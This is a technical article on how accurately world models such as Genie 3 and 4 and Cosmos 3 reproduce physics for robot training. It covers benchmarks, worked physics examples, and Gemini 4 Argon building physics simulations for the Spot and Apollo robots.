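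Street View could give a delivery robot a realistic starting view of the street where it will work, with the right shopfronts, kerbs and crossings. But it determines only the starting location. After the robot turns a corner, Genie may invent a street that looks right for the neighbourhood but has steps where the real one has a ramp. The photograph may also be out of date, and it can't show how people on that street will react to a robot. The Decoder's *Google pairs its Genie world model with Street View* reported soft textures, unstable geometry and surreal transitions in early examples.

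Google could use Street View to measure this drift. It could start a generated world at one Street View location, move along the road to the next, and compare the generated view with the real photograph taken there. Comparing the positions of doors, kerbs and crossings would show how quickly the generated street departs from the real one. Google does not appear to have published such a comparison.

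Waymo's simulator can also convert video from a dashboard camera or phone into a simulation with camera and lidar data. Waymo says this gives the highest degree of realism because the simulation comes from actual footage. The video shows a stretch of road rather than a single starting view, so less of the scene has to be invented while the car stays close to the filmed route. The lidar distances are still estimates because an ordinary camera doesn't record them.

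### Whether Waymo uses Genie 4

As of early December 2026, Waymo does not appear to have announced a version of its simulator based on Genie 4. Google still offers Genie 3 alongside Genie 4 in Project Genie, according to AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026).

Waymo could use Genie 4's sound to simulate sirens, which drivers often hear before they see the emergency vehicle. To switch from Genie 3, Waymo would probably have to repeat the training for lidar and driving controls, then check the new simulator for errors that the old one didn't have. Waymo would first need to know whether objects move more accurately in Genie 4 than in Genie 3, because better-looking video alone would not justify that work.

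## Physics errors measured in generated video

No published measurement shows whether objects move more accurately in Genie 4 than in Genie 3. Researchers have compared Genie 3 with a game engine, and only 3 of 15 generated chain reactions ran correctly to the end. Tests since 2024 have also found that the physics is often wrong in realistic-looking video. How much these errors matter depends on the robot's task, because an error that would ruin a grasp may be harmless when a robot is looking for the kitchen.

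### Coloured shapes and filmed experiments

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang et al., 2024) trained video generators on footage from a simple two-dimensional simulator in which shapes moved and collided according to Newton's laws. The researchers therefore knew the correct position of every shape in every frame and which speeds and sizes appeared in the training footage. The generators predicted familiar kinds of motion almost perfectly but failed on speeds and sizes outside the training range, and using larger generators did not help. A shape that started at an unfamiliar speed tended to speed up or slow down towards one from the training footage.

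The generators seemed to copy the most similar example they had seen instead of applying a rule. Similarity depended most on colour, followed by size, speed and shape. This is a bad sign for robot training, because a policy that is still learning makes many movements that nobody has filmed. *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* similarly concluded in 2026 that current generators have learned that objects usually fall and liquids usually flow, but that nothing in them enforces a physical law.

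*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark based on real footage. A model receives the start of a filmed experiment and has to predict the rest. The experiments cover solid objects, fluids, optics, magnetism and heat. The researchers filmed each one twice and used the difference between the two takes to set the top score, because a repeated spill, for example, never spreads in exactly the same way. The models tested at the time got some experiments right, but most of their predictions were poor, and the models that produced the most realistic video were not the most accurate.

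Written prompts make such results harder to interpret, as with DeepMind's pipette clip. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) gives the example of a generated apple that may fall only because the prompt described it falling.

The scoring also affects what a test can detect. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a clip one point for each of five physical rules it obeys: objects must not move without a force, change shape, pass through each other or float, and liquids must flow naturally. A cup that slides twice as far as it should breaks none of these rules, yet a robot that learned from it would push real cups too gently. To find that error, a tester has to measure distances and speeds.

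### Genie 3 against a game engine

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured physics errors in generated video in *WMEval*. They built nine scenes in Unity, a widely used game engine, and sent the same actions to Unity and to six world models. Unity records every object's position and speed. The world models produce only pictures, so other programs estimated these values from the video. One of the six models was Project Genie, which still ran Genie 3 when the study came out in October 2026.

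| Measurement | Project Genie | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Match between the motion and the command in a ball-rolling scene (1 = same direction, −1 = opposite) | −0.33 | LingBot-World: 1.00 |
| Complete chain reactions | 3 of 15 | Unity: 13 of 15 |
| Error in momentum and energy at billiards | 26.8% | Unity: 4.9% |
| Distance of a car from its correct final position | 9.4 m | Matrix-Game 2.0: 29.7 m |
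| Consistency of the main character's appearance over a full camera turn at billiards | 29.8% | LingBot-World: 88.1% |
| Disagreement between shadows about the sun's direction | 66° | LingBot-World: 60° |

In the chain reaction, a ball rolls into an object, which topples and starts a cascade. An AI judge answered questions about each stage from the video. For Project Genie's videos, 90 per cent of its answers about single stages were correct, so most stages looked plausible when viewed separately. If each of four stages goes right 90 per cent of the time, all four go right 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴), but only 20 per cent of Project Genie's videos were correct throughout. None of the ten runs in which the ball struck the object directly or at a glancing angle was correct throughout.

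The Unity chains were correct by definition, so Unity's score of 13 measures how often the judge was wrong. Unity's 4.9 per cent error likewise comes from estimating speeds from video. Project Genie's errors were about five times larger.

The billiards figure combines momentum, which is proportional to speed, with kinetic energy, which is proportional to the square of speed. If both count equally, a ball rolling 17 per cent too fast has an error of 27 per cent, the average of 17 per cent too much momentum and 37 per cent too much energy. Project Genie's ball also finished an average of 0.83 metres from the right place. That would be nearly a third of the length of a full-size carom table, though Hu and colleagues call it close.

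Some of the disagreement may come from the controls. A program translated each Unity action into the nearest one the world model accepted, and a key press in Project Genie may accelerate a car harder than the matching Unity command. That could account for part of the 9.4-metre overshoot. It is less likely to explain the ball-rolling scene, where the motion on average went against the command. In two other scenes, Project Genie followed the commanded direction almost perfectly.

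The NeurIPS talk abstract *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, which predates these tests, described Genie 3 as able to model complex properties such as water and lighting. The lighting test only partly supports this. Project Genie's shadows were fairly steady from frame to frame, but the shadows of different objects implied sun directions 66 degrees apart. A viewer might never notice this mismatch, and most robots would not need to detect it.

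The water test used a sealed bottle that tilts and shakes. The visible area of the liquid was much less steady in Project Genie's video than in video from another model, HY-WorldPlay, although Project Genie's results varied greatly between runs. HY-WorldPlay also scored much better on visual similarity, even though it drew the bottle at about half its proper size. The background filled most of the picture and matched well, so the bottle's wrong size had little effect on the score.

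Several of the researchers work for Unity, which has a commercial interest in the comparison, and most of the results average only five runs. But if Project Genie and Unity were equally good, a gap as large as the one in the chain-reaction test would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

### A competitor's test of Genie 4

The only published physics test that includes Genie 4 appears to come from a competitor. TensorWorld, a Chinese company founded in July 2026, makes a robot world model called TensorOrbit. 新智元's *打穿谷歌Genie4！成立4个月的中国黑马亮出“真”物理世界模拟器* (2026), a promotional article, describes how outside judges compared TensorOrbit with four other models. The judges saw a real recording of a robot arm and two generated versions, without knowing which model had made each one, and picked the version that better reproduced the task, the movement and the physics.

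They chose TensorOrbit over Nvidia's Cosmos 3 in 72.6 per cent of comparisons, over Kling 4.0 in 77.6 per cent, over Seedance 2.5 in 80.7 per cent and over Genie 4 in 92.3 per cent. These percentages measure how often TensorOrbit was judged closer to the recording, but not how much closer it was. TensorWorld ran the study itself, and the article does not give the number of comparisons.

According to 新智元, every model received the same arm movements, but Genie 4 has no input for joint commands. If TensorWorld described the movements in words, Genie 4 received much less information than TensorOrbit. Kling and Seedance, which are general video generators, probably had the same limitation but did better than Genie 4, possibly because they can take longer to generate a clip, while Genie 4 has to finish a frame every 42 milliseconds.

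The article also describes a good test of cause and effect but gives no score for it. In both versions of the test, an arm reaches for an object and withdraws along the same path. In the first, the fingers close on the object before the arm withdraws, so the object has to move with it. In the second, the fingers close only after leaving the object, so it has to stay where it was. Only the timing of the fingers differs, so a model that usually draws successful grasps would get the second version wrong.

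### Whether the predictions help an agent

A world model can make physical errors and still be useful. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *plausible* if it preserves the structure of a scene, *controllable* if it also predicts how an action changes the scene, and *actionable* if its predictions measurably improve what an agent does.

*World-in-World* (2025) tests whether world models help an agent choose its actions. The agent works in four simulated environments. Before acting, it uses a world model to generate the results of several possible actions. It then carries out the most promising one in the environment, observes the actual result and plans again. The main score is how often the agent completes its task.

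Controllability, meaning how faithfully the video followed the proposed action, mattered more to success than visual quality, and better-looking video did not guarantee better results. Suppose a robot at a corridor junction uses a model to predict what it would see after turning left and after turning right. If the model generates a beautiful kitchen both times, the predictions don't help the robot choose a direction. A model that generates blurry video but shows a kitchen on the left and a cupboard on the right is far more useful.

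The study also found that further training on recordings of actions and their results helped more than switching to a better video generator. If this holds for Genie 4, a robot developer would gain more from a modest set of recordings from the right robot than from Genie 4's improved realism. Agents in the study also did considerably better when the world model used more computing time during the task. This could become expensive with Genie 4, because generating eight possible futures of five seconds each would cost about $4 at the public price, and the agent might need to do this before every decision.

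*WorldArena* (2026), a newer benchmark, applies the same principle to robot arms. Six world models planned movements for a simulated robot that had to adjust a bottle or press a bell. Several succeeded some of the time, but all did much worse than policies such as π0.5, especially over longer sequences. The benchmark also used two world models to test policies, which succeeded more often in both than in the conventional simulator. According to the paper, the models may have partly overfitted to successful recordings, the same bias that Xu and colleagues found in Ctrl-World.

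*World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) treats such tests as stricter than comparing a clip with a recording, because small errors can accumulate once an agent acts on the predictions.

*From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes RoboWM-Bench, which works out a robot's movements from a generated video and then carries them out physically. If the arm in the video lifts a cup without gripping it properly, the executed movement will fail. This approach would suit Genie 4 particularly well because it needs no joint-command input. A laboratory with a UR5 could generate a pipetting video like DeepMind's, recover the joint angles from the images, replay them on the arm and check whether any liquid reached the well.

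### One pixel and one frame

Even a perfect video leaves out fine detail. Genie 4 generates 720p video, 1,280 pixels wide, at 24 frames per second. If the view spans one metre of table, each pixel covers about 0.8 millimetres. Each frame lasts about 42 milliseconds, and a robot controller that runs 1,000 times a second acts about 42 times in that period.

An object dropped from rest falls a distance

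d = ½gt²

after a time t. The table shows what this means for the picture.

| Time after release | Distance fallen | Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms, a typical physics-engine step | 0.02 mm | 0.03 |
| 10 ms | 0.5 mm | 0.6 |
| 42 ms, one frame | 8.5 mm | 11 |
| 83 ms, two frames | 34 mm | 44 |

A bottle that begins to slip can be nearly a centimetre lower in the next frame. A real hand with touch sensors could tighten its grip after ten milliseconds, before the bottle has moved a whole pixel.

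Depth is harder to judge than sideways movement. An object ten centimetres wide and a metre from the camera covers 128 pixels. Moving it one centimetre sideways shifts it by 13 pixels, but moving it one centimetre towards the camera makes it only about 1.3 pixels wider. Edges in a generated world can easily flicker by that much, so a fingertip may appear to touch a bottle that is still a centimetre behind it.

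A developer can move the camera closer so that each pixel covers a smaller distance. Higher frame rates are also feasible. *NVIDIA, 행동과 제어 입력에 반응해 다음 장면을 생성하는 Cosmos 3 월드 시뮬레이션* (2026) reports that Sim-Bimanual, a version of Cosmos 3 for two-armed robots, generates 48 frames a second on one Nvidia GB300 chip, but at only 640 by 352 pixels.

A world model can also predict the combined result of all 42 control steps in one frame, as long as nothing important happens in between. That condition usually holds when a robot pushes a box slowly, but it fails when the robot catches a slipping bottle, because the result depends on how the controller responds within the frame.

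### From finding a room to pouring a drink

The table puts six tasks in rough order of how much they depend on accurate physics.

| Task | Quantities that decide the result | What a picture reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a room | The layout; forces hardly matter | Whatever part of the layout is in view |
| Avoiding a person | Friction between wheels and floor; the person's next step | Positions and speeds, but not friction or intentions |
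| Pushing a box | Friction and the position of the mass inside | Very little until the box moves |
| Grasping a slippery bottle | Friction and grip force | A slip, once it has begun |
| Inserting a peg | Contact force and a very small gap | Almost nothing |
| Pouring a drink | Volume and rate of flow | The level in a clear glass, but not in an opaque jug |

A robot looking for a room can tolerate a door that is half a metre out of place, as long as the door is still there when the robot looks back. Genie 3 did not maintain this consistency well. In a garden scene, Hu and colleagues found that Project Genie's average error in the depth of landmark objects was more than 100 per cent. An agent could still learn to recognise a kitchen in such a world, but it would get poor practice at remembering where the kitchen was.

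To avoid a person, a robot must judge its stopping distance. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second that takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared stops in about 0.9 metres. If a wet floor halves its braking, it needs 1.4 metres. In a generated world, a floor that looks wet may not lengthen the stop, as with the snow in Waymo's simulator. That error, or a generated person who always steps aside, would matter much more than an error of a few centimetres in the person's position.

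If all the books in a closed box are at one end, the box may turn when a robot pushes it. The first image doesn't show where the books are, but a policy can correct for the turn as it begins by moving the robot's finger towards the heavy end, without being given the mass beforehand. The same end has to stay heavy for the next push, which is not certain in a generated world.

Grasping depends on a force that is almost invisible. Two fingers can hold a bottle of mass m only if each presses with a force of at least

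N = mg/(2μ)

where μ is the friction coefficient. A half-kilogram bottle needs about 5 newtons from each finger when μ is 0.5, and about 12 newtons when it is wet and μ is 0.2. The fingers look nearly the same in both cases. If the generated bottle rises whenever the fingers surround it, a policy can learn to grip too lightly and will drop the real bottle. Speakers from six Chinese companies that build world models agreed at a forum in July 2026 that force and touch are essential inputs, according to 虎嗅网's *六条路线，一个共识* (2026).

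A peg ten millimetres across in a hole of 10.1 millimetres leaves a gap of about an eighth of a pixel. A close-up covering five centimetres would widen this to two or three pixels but still not show the force. If the peg is resting on the rim of the hole and the arm gives way by a millimetre for every ten newtons, moving the arm down another half a millimetre adds five newtons of force while the peg stays still. Robots often find the hole by feeling for such changes in force, and a policy cannot practise this with pictures alone.

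A picture can show the result of pouring quite precisely. In a clear glass six centimetres across, a rise of one pixel is about two millilitres. The difficulty is keeping the total amount of liquid constant from frame to frame as it moves from the jug to the glass. A policy that tracks the level can cope if the glass fills a little too quickly, but it can't learn much if liquid appears or vanishes. The unsteady liquid in Project Genie's sealed bottle suggests that this could happen. The policy also has to estimate how much is left in the jug, because that determines how far to tilt it.

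The order would change with the details. Tipping water into a bucket, for example, is easier than inserting a tight peg.

### When rough physics is enough

A robot may be able to learn from imperfect physics. People pick up bottles without calculating friction, and a policy that corrects its mistakes may likewise need only a rough prediction. Training in varied scenes can also make the policy more robust, as in domain randomization. Physics engines make errors too, especially with contact, cloth and liquids.

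Practice in Ctrl-World more than doubled a real robot arm's success rate, even though the simulator is coarse. Each pixel covers about three millimetres when the view is a metre wide, and at five frames per second a dropped object would fall 20 centimetres before the next frame. The policy could already grasp objects before this practice.

A policy could probably cope with some of the errors measured in Genie 3. For example, a cup that leaves the robot's finger 17 per cent too fast slides 37 per cent too far, or about 14 centimetres instead of 10. A policy trained on that cup would push the real one too gently, then nudge it again when it stopped short. A chain reaction that Genie 3 gets wrong is more serious because the policy learns the wrong result for an action.

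Varying the generated scenes does not correct errors the model makes consistently. When all ten chain reactions with a direct or glancing hit go wrong, changing the wallpaper or the colour of the ball is unlikely to produce correct ones. A developer would have to identify the outcomes the model consistently gets wrong and then correct them with real recordings, as the VLAW team did.

The point about engines is partly right. 新智元 says that objects pass through one another when conventional simulators have to handle soft materials and liquids. The liquid in the Unity test was a stylised approximation, so a world model could lose points for drawing water more realistically than Unity does. The measurements favour the engine for rolling and colliding solid objects, but are inconclusive for cloth and liquids. A fair test, which nobody appears to have published, would film a robot folding a towel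 and compare both an engine's simulation and Genie 4's with the film.

Learned simulators can also work from 3D data instead of flat pictures. In *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, Wang, Chou and colleagues represent a scene as three-dimensional particles and include signals from touch sensors. Their model handles cloth and runs at more than 50 frames per second on a single graphics card. They warn that the cloth looks strange if a user moves the arms to positions the training data doesn't cover.

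A simulator can also learn its physics from a physics engine instead of from video. 新智元 reports that SuperMimic, from the University of California, Berkeley, used a neural network as the simulator to train a whole-body humanoid controller in three hours on one H100 chip. The controller failed 25 times on 129,000 reference movements, compared with 179 for the best earlier method. The network had learned from a rigid-body engine, and the researchers tested it only on flat ground, so the result is weak evidence about cloth or about physics learned from video.

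Nvidia's Sim-Transfer, one of four models Joshi (2026) announced in *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation*, combines a physics engine with a neural network. The engine calculates the contacts and the position of every surface, and the network turns the result into realistic camera images. O’Shei (2026), in *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering*, argues that this is far more reliable for checking robot control than having a network predict the movement as well.

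That is plausible for a peg or a cup, because the engine can supply the contact force and the network cannot remove the cup from the engine's record. The network could still draw the cup in the wrong place, and a towel would fold only as well as the engine simulates it. Nvidia writes in its technical report that developers still need to check whether the new models are good enough for training and testing policies. Google had Gemini 4 Argon practise in a physics engine, rather than in Genie, before moving a real robot.

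## Gemini 4 Argon: practice in a physics engine before the real robot moves

In October 2026, shortly before the Genie 4 launch, Google showed Gemini 4 Argon building physics simulations and using them to prepare real robots for new tasks. A four-legged robot learned to open a bin with a foot pedal, and a humanoid learned to throw beanbags through a hole in a board. Google has published no comparable result for a robot prepared in a generated world.

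### Spot and the foot-pedal bin

Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, has 12 leg joints and an arm with six more. In the task that Rao describes, it had to find two soda cans and drop them into a bin with a pedal-operated lid. An earlier Gemini model had already helped Spot pick up shoes and cans in a home, according to Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics*. The pedal makes this task harder, because Spot has to press it with one foot, balance on the other three and hold the can over the open bin.

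Argon built a copy of the bin with moving parts in MuJoCo, and practised standing on three legs and stepping on the pedal. Simulation is a sensible place to practise balance. If Spot lifts its front-right foot while its weight is over the middle of all four feet, the weight lies exactly on the edge of the triangle formed by the other three. A small nudge could then tip it over, so Spot has to shift its body back and to the left before lifting the foot.

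Before lowering the real foot, Argon had to check in the front cameras that its target was centred on the pedal. The prompt also required Argon to run two checking agents before releasing the can, one for the foot and one for the hand's position over the bin. These checks rely on real camera images, whereas in the Scrabble experiment Argon inspected generated video.

Rao doesn't say how many attempts the task took or compare the result with a robot that had not practised, so the account doesn't show how much the simulation helped. The prompt also uses an existing "spot-mobile-manipulation" skill, and Rao doesn't say how much of the walking and gripping that skill handles. Argon may have needed to model only the bin, since ready-made simulations of Spot and other robots were already available in *MuJoCo Playground* (2025). *MuJoCo Playground* also showed that policies trained in many of its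 environments worked on real robots without further training.

### What a picture leaves out

According to Rao, Argon can build a simulation from a robot's camera images, a video filmed from a person's viewpoint or a drawing on paper. A simulated pedal bin, for example, needs at least a body, a lid and a pedal, with hinges in the right places and a link that raises the lid when the pedal goes down. A photograph of the closed bin does not show that link, so Argon has to infer it from prior knowledge of bins.

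Sizes and distances are easier. Two cameras a distance B apart see the same point at slightly different places in their images. If the difference is s pixels and the focal length is f pixels, the point is at a distance

Z = fB/s

With cameras ten centimetres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object three metres away shifts by about 33 pixels between the two images. An error of half a pixel changes the estimated distance by about 4.5 centimetres. A single photograph doesn't determine scale, because a desk half the size at half the distance looks the same, but an object of known size in the picture can provide it.

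The other quantities require a guess or a physical test.

| Quantity | What images reveal | How a robot could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | Size and apparent material, but not whether the object is hollow or full | Lift it and read the load on the motors |
| Friction | Whether a surface looks rough or smooth | Push the object and record how far it slides |
| Hinge stiffness | Almost nothing until the hinge moves | Press the pedal and record the force at several angles |

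Spot could fall if the simulation gets the pedal's stiffness wrong. Suppose the robot weighs 40 kilograms and its centre of mass is half a metre horizontally from the pedal. If the pedal pushes back with 40 newtons, the point where the other three feet have to support the robot moves about six centimetres away from the pedal. At 80 newtons, it moves about 13 centimetres. A stance with ten centimetres to spare would work in a simulation that assumed the softer pedal, but if the real pedal were the stiffer one, the robot would begin to tip before pushing it all the way down.

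Engineers correct such guesses by *system identification*. They send the same commands to the real machine and to the simulation, then look for the values of mass, friction and stiffness, written together as p, that minimise

Σₜ |x_real(t) − x_sim(t, p)|²

where x is the recorded position at time t. MuJoCo's newer Playground software includes a tool that does this for a robot's joints.

World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R)* (2026) describes a similar check on whole tasks. The company rebuilds a real task in simulation, replays the same sequence of actions in both and compares how the objects respond. It lists shape, weight and friction as uncertain, and cables and packaging as hard to capture with simple models. World Labs trained its policies entirely in simulation. Several then ran on real robots for an hour without intervention, including one that routed and plugged in cables. The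 company selected these results itself, but an hour of continuous work is better evidence of reliability than a short clip.

### Seven bags in a row

In the other Google demonstration, Apollo, the Apptronik humanoid, learned cornhole, a game in which players throw small bags at a sloping board with a hole in it. 何 (2026), in *AI 模型 Gemini 4 Argon 觀看影片學習 助機器人精準投擲*, describes four steps:

1. Argon watched a video of a person playing, tracked the swing of the arm and the throw, and translated them into movements of Apollo's joints and hand.
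2. It used the cameras in Apollo's head to measure the position of the board, and built a physics simulation containing the board and the robot's body.
3. It practised in the simulation, adjusting the posture and the swing until the arm moved through a smooth arc.
4. On the real robot, it watched where each bag went and moved the release point by a few centimetres.

Apollo then threw seven bags in a row through the hole. The form of the throw came from the video, and the location of Apollo's board came from the robot's cameras. The simulation adapted the throw to Apollo's joints, which differ from a person's, and the final aim came from real throws.

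The figure of seven successes comes from Google, according to SecurityLab's *Робот посмотрел одно видео и научился новому трюку* (2026), which notes that the company has not disclosed how many throws came before. If Apollo threw only those seven bags after its last adjustment, its true success rate is probably at least 65 per cent. If the seven successes came from a longer session, they are weaker evidence, because a robot that succeeds with 60 per cent of its throws has about a 43 per cent chance of getting seven in a row somewhere in 50 throws.

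Throwing is difficult for current robot policies. In *PhyDEX* (2026), three vision-language-action policies attempted throwing tasks in a physics engine, and only 5.6 per cent of the throws succeeded. Most of the successful tasks involved objects with evenly distributed mass and stationary targets. No policy completed a task with a moving target. Cornhole is close to the easier tasks because the board does not move. Apollo could also repeat the same throw and correct it after each result, so its seven successes do not show that it could throw an unfamiliar object at a new target.

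### A bag that stops short

Friction matters in cornhole because a bag often lands on the board and slides up to the hole. Suppose that the board slopes upwards at an angle θ of 10 degrees and that a bag starts sliding at v = 2 metres per second after it lands. It stops after a distance

d = v² / (2g(sin θ + μ cos θ))

If the simulation uses a friction coefficient μ of 0.3, the bag slides 43 centimetres, so Argon would learn to land it 43 centimetres below the centre of the hole. If the real coefficient is 0.5, the bag slides 31 centimetres and stops about 13 centimetres short of the centre. A standard hole is about 15 centimetres wide, so the throw misses. Higher friction would also slow the bag more on impact, so the real error would be larger.

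On the real robot, this mistake would make the bags repeatedly land where Argon intended but then stop short. If they landed in the wrong place, the more likely causes would be errors in the throw's speed or the measured distance to the board. Argon could tell these cases apart by using its camera to record where each bag lands and where it stops.

A small change to the release can correct the throw. A simple calculation for a 70-centimetre arm swinging underarm at five metres per second shows that releasing the bag 4.5 centimetres later along the arc carries it about 13 centimetres further. This fits the few centimetres that 何 reports, although Google has not said that friction caused Apollo's early errors.

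Changing the release point leaves the wrong friction value in the simulation. If someone moved the board or raised its slope, Argon would practise with the same error and might need another series of real throws. It would be better to correct the simulation too, by solving the formula for μ with the measured slide of 31 centimetres. This gives the true value of 0.5, which any further practice would use. The published account describes an adjustment to the throw, but not to the simulation.

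### A desk rebuilt from one photograph

SecurityLab reports an internal Google test in which Argon built a simulation for robot arms from one photograph of a desk, devised 77 tasks and generated more than 4,500 practice episodes, or about 58 per task. After training on this data, a real robot's success rate rose from 56 to 75 per cent, and its average time per task fell from 35 to 24 seconds. These results fit one use Rao lists for Argon, "action improvement via simulation".

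The desk result is more informative than the throws because it compares the robot before and after practice. However, SecurityLab does not give the number of real trials. A gain of 19 points would be unlikely to be luck with 100 trials before and 100 after, but luck could easily explain it with 25 of each. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of practising on the reconstructed desk from the effect of extra training in general. Testing a second robot that practised for as long on a generic simulated desk would help to separate them.

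No outside group has confirmed any of these results, according to SecurityLab, and Google has not shown how well the new skills work when conditions change. Besides one video or photograph, the results also depended on Argon's general training and on robot software that turned its plans into movement.

### Building a scene or generating one

Google offers developers both physics engines and generated worlds. Google Cloud's *Build safe, adaptive physical agents* lists Genie 3 alongside MuJoCo-Warp, a version of the MuJoCo physics engine that runs up to 100 times faster than the standard one. The table compares the two kinds of simulator for robot practice.

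| | Physics engine | Generated world such as Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build a scene | Weeks by hand, or hours with Argon in the cornhole case | Very short, since a picture or a prompt is enough |
| Variety | Only objects and effects that someone, or Argon, has modelled | Almost anything a prompt can describe |
| Explicit state | Exact positions, speeds and contact forces | Pictures and sound |
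| Contact accuracy | Approximate, but tests on the real object can improve it | Learned from video, with no forces |
| Finding an error | Restart from the same state and change one value | No value to change, and the same start can lead to different results |

Argon weakens what has been one of the main arguments for generated worlds, that scenes in a physics engine take a long time to build. 何 reports that Argon cuts this time from weeks to hours, though SecurityLab points out that Google has not published a comparison of speed or cost with traditional methods. A developer also builds the scene only once. If a robot then practises the same throw thousands of times, a few hours of preparation are a small part of the work, while a generated world at Genie 4's public price costs money for every second of practice.

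Generated worlds still offer more variety. Argon could write simulations of a hundred pedal bins by changing their sizes and springs, but each would contain only what MuJoCo can represent. Genie 4 could put the bin in any untidy kitchen. That would help test whether a robot recognises the bin, but it wouldn't help teach the robot how hard to press the pedal.

Errors are easier to trace in the engine than in a generated world. If the simulated bag slides too far, an engineer can change the friction value and replay the same throw. In a generated world, the error may come from the prompt, the picture, the training video or chance, and the developer can only generate more clips and look for a pattern.

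Automatic modelling brings a new danger because Argon can fill in every mass and stiffness with a plausible number that nobody has measured, and the scene will still run smoothly. A person who models a bin by hand knows which numbers were guesses. Argon could reduce the risk by marking each value as measured or estimated, so that a developer knows which ones to test before the real robot moves.

### Physics from the engine, pictures from a network

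Developers can also combine a physics engine with a video model, and one such system has results on real robots. *RoboRender* (Huang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) created demonstrations in two simulators, MuJoCo and OmniGibson, and used a video model to make them look real. A policy trained on plain simulator images often fails in a real kitchen. The method addresses this weakness, which the Spot and Apollo cases largely avoid.

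A scripted planner first completes the task, such as opening a drawer, in the engine. The engine records the robot's commands and the distance to every visible surface. The video model then receives the distances, an image of the simulated arm and a written description of the materials, lighting and background. It generates realistic video in which the drawer and the arm keep the shapes and movements from the engine. The recorded commands therefore still match the video, and a policy can learn to imitate them.

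Huang and colleagues tested the resulting policies on eight real tasks, including moving objects, opening a fridge and driving to a table to pick up a radio. The policies succeeded 71 per cent of the time on average, without training on real demonstrations of these tasks. That was about 7.1 times the rate for policies trained on plain simulator images and 3.6 times the rate for those trained with randomized textures and lighting, which implies rates of roughly 10 and 20 per cent. The video model had learned from about 130,000 real robot clips, but two of the three robots in the tests did not appear in them.

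Generating several videos of each simulated run, with different descriptions, raised success by up to 65 percentage points on the opening tasks but by no more than 10 on picking up and placing objects. The model can also add objects that weren't in the simulation. A policy can learn to ignore clutter from a mug added this way, but the mug doesn't exist in the physics engine, so the policy can't learn what happens when the robot's arm hits it.

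RoboRender generates its video after the simulated run has finished, so the policy does not react to the realistic images during the run. Nvidia's Sim-Transfer, the version of Cosmos 3 that draws images from an engine's calculations, works live. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) explains that Sim-Transfer can follow depth maps, outlines or maps that label each object. After the opening frame, it generates images in groups of at least four, and the engine must supply the data for a whole group before the network starts on it. At 24 frames per second, four frames last a sixth of a second, so a policy that relies on these images must commit to its movements for at least that long before it can see their effect. That delay is acceptable for a robot crossing a room, but a dropped object falls about 14 centimetres in the same time.

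A more tentative approach uses a much simpler simulator. *Simulator-as-Proxy World Model for Robot Manipulation* (2026) guides a video model with rules that have no trained parameters, and compares the results with real video from 293 episodes of robots closing their grippers. Simple rules are quick to run and easy to inspect, but the video model has to predict more of the contact.

Realistic pictures do not correct a wrong friction value in the engine. *From Generation to Simulation* describes a system, OrbiSim, that addresses both the physics and the appearance. It stores an explicit physical state, uses a network only to draw that state, and can estimate mass, friction and elasticity from observations. For a bag sliding on a board, a video of a few real throws might be enough to correct the friction value before the robot practises again.
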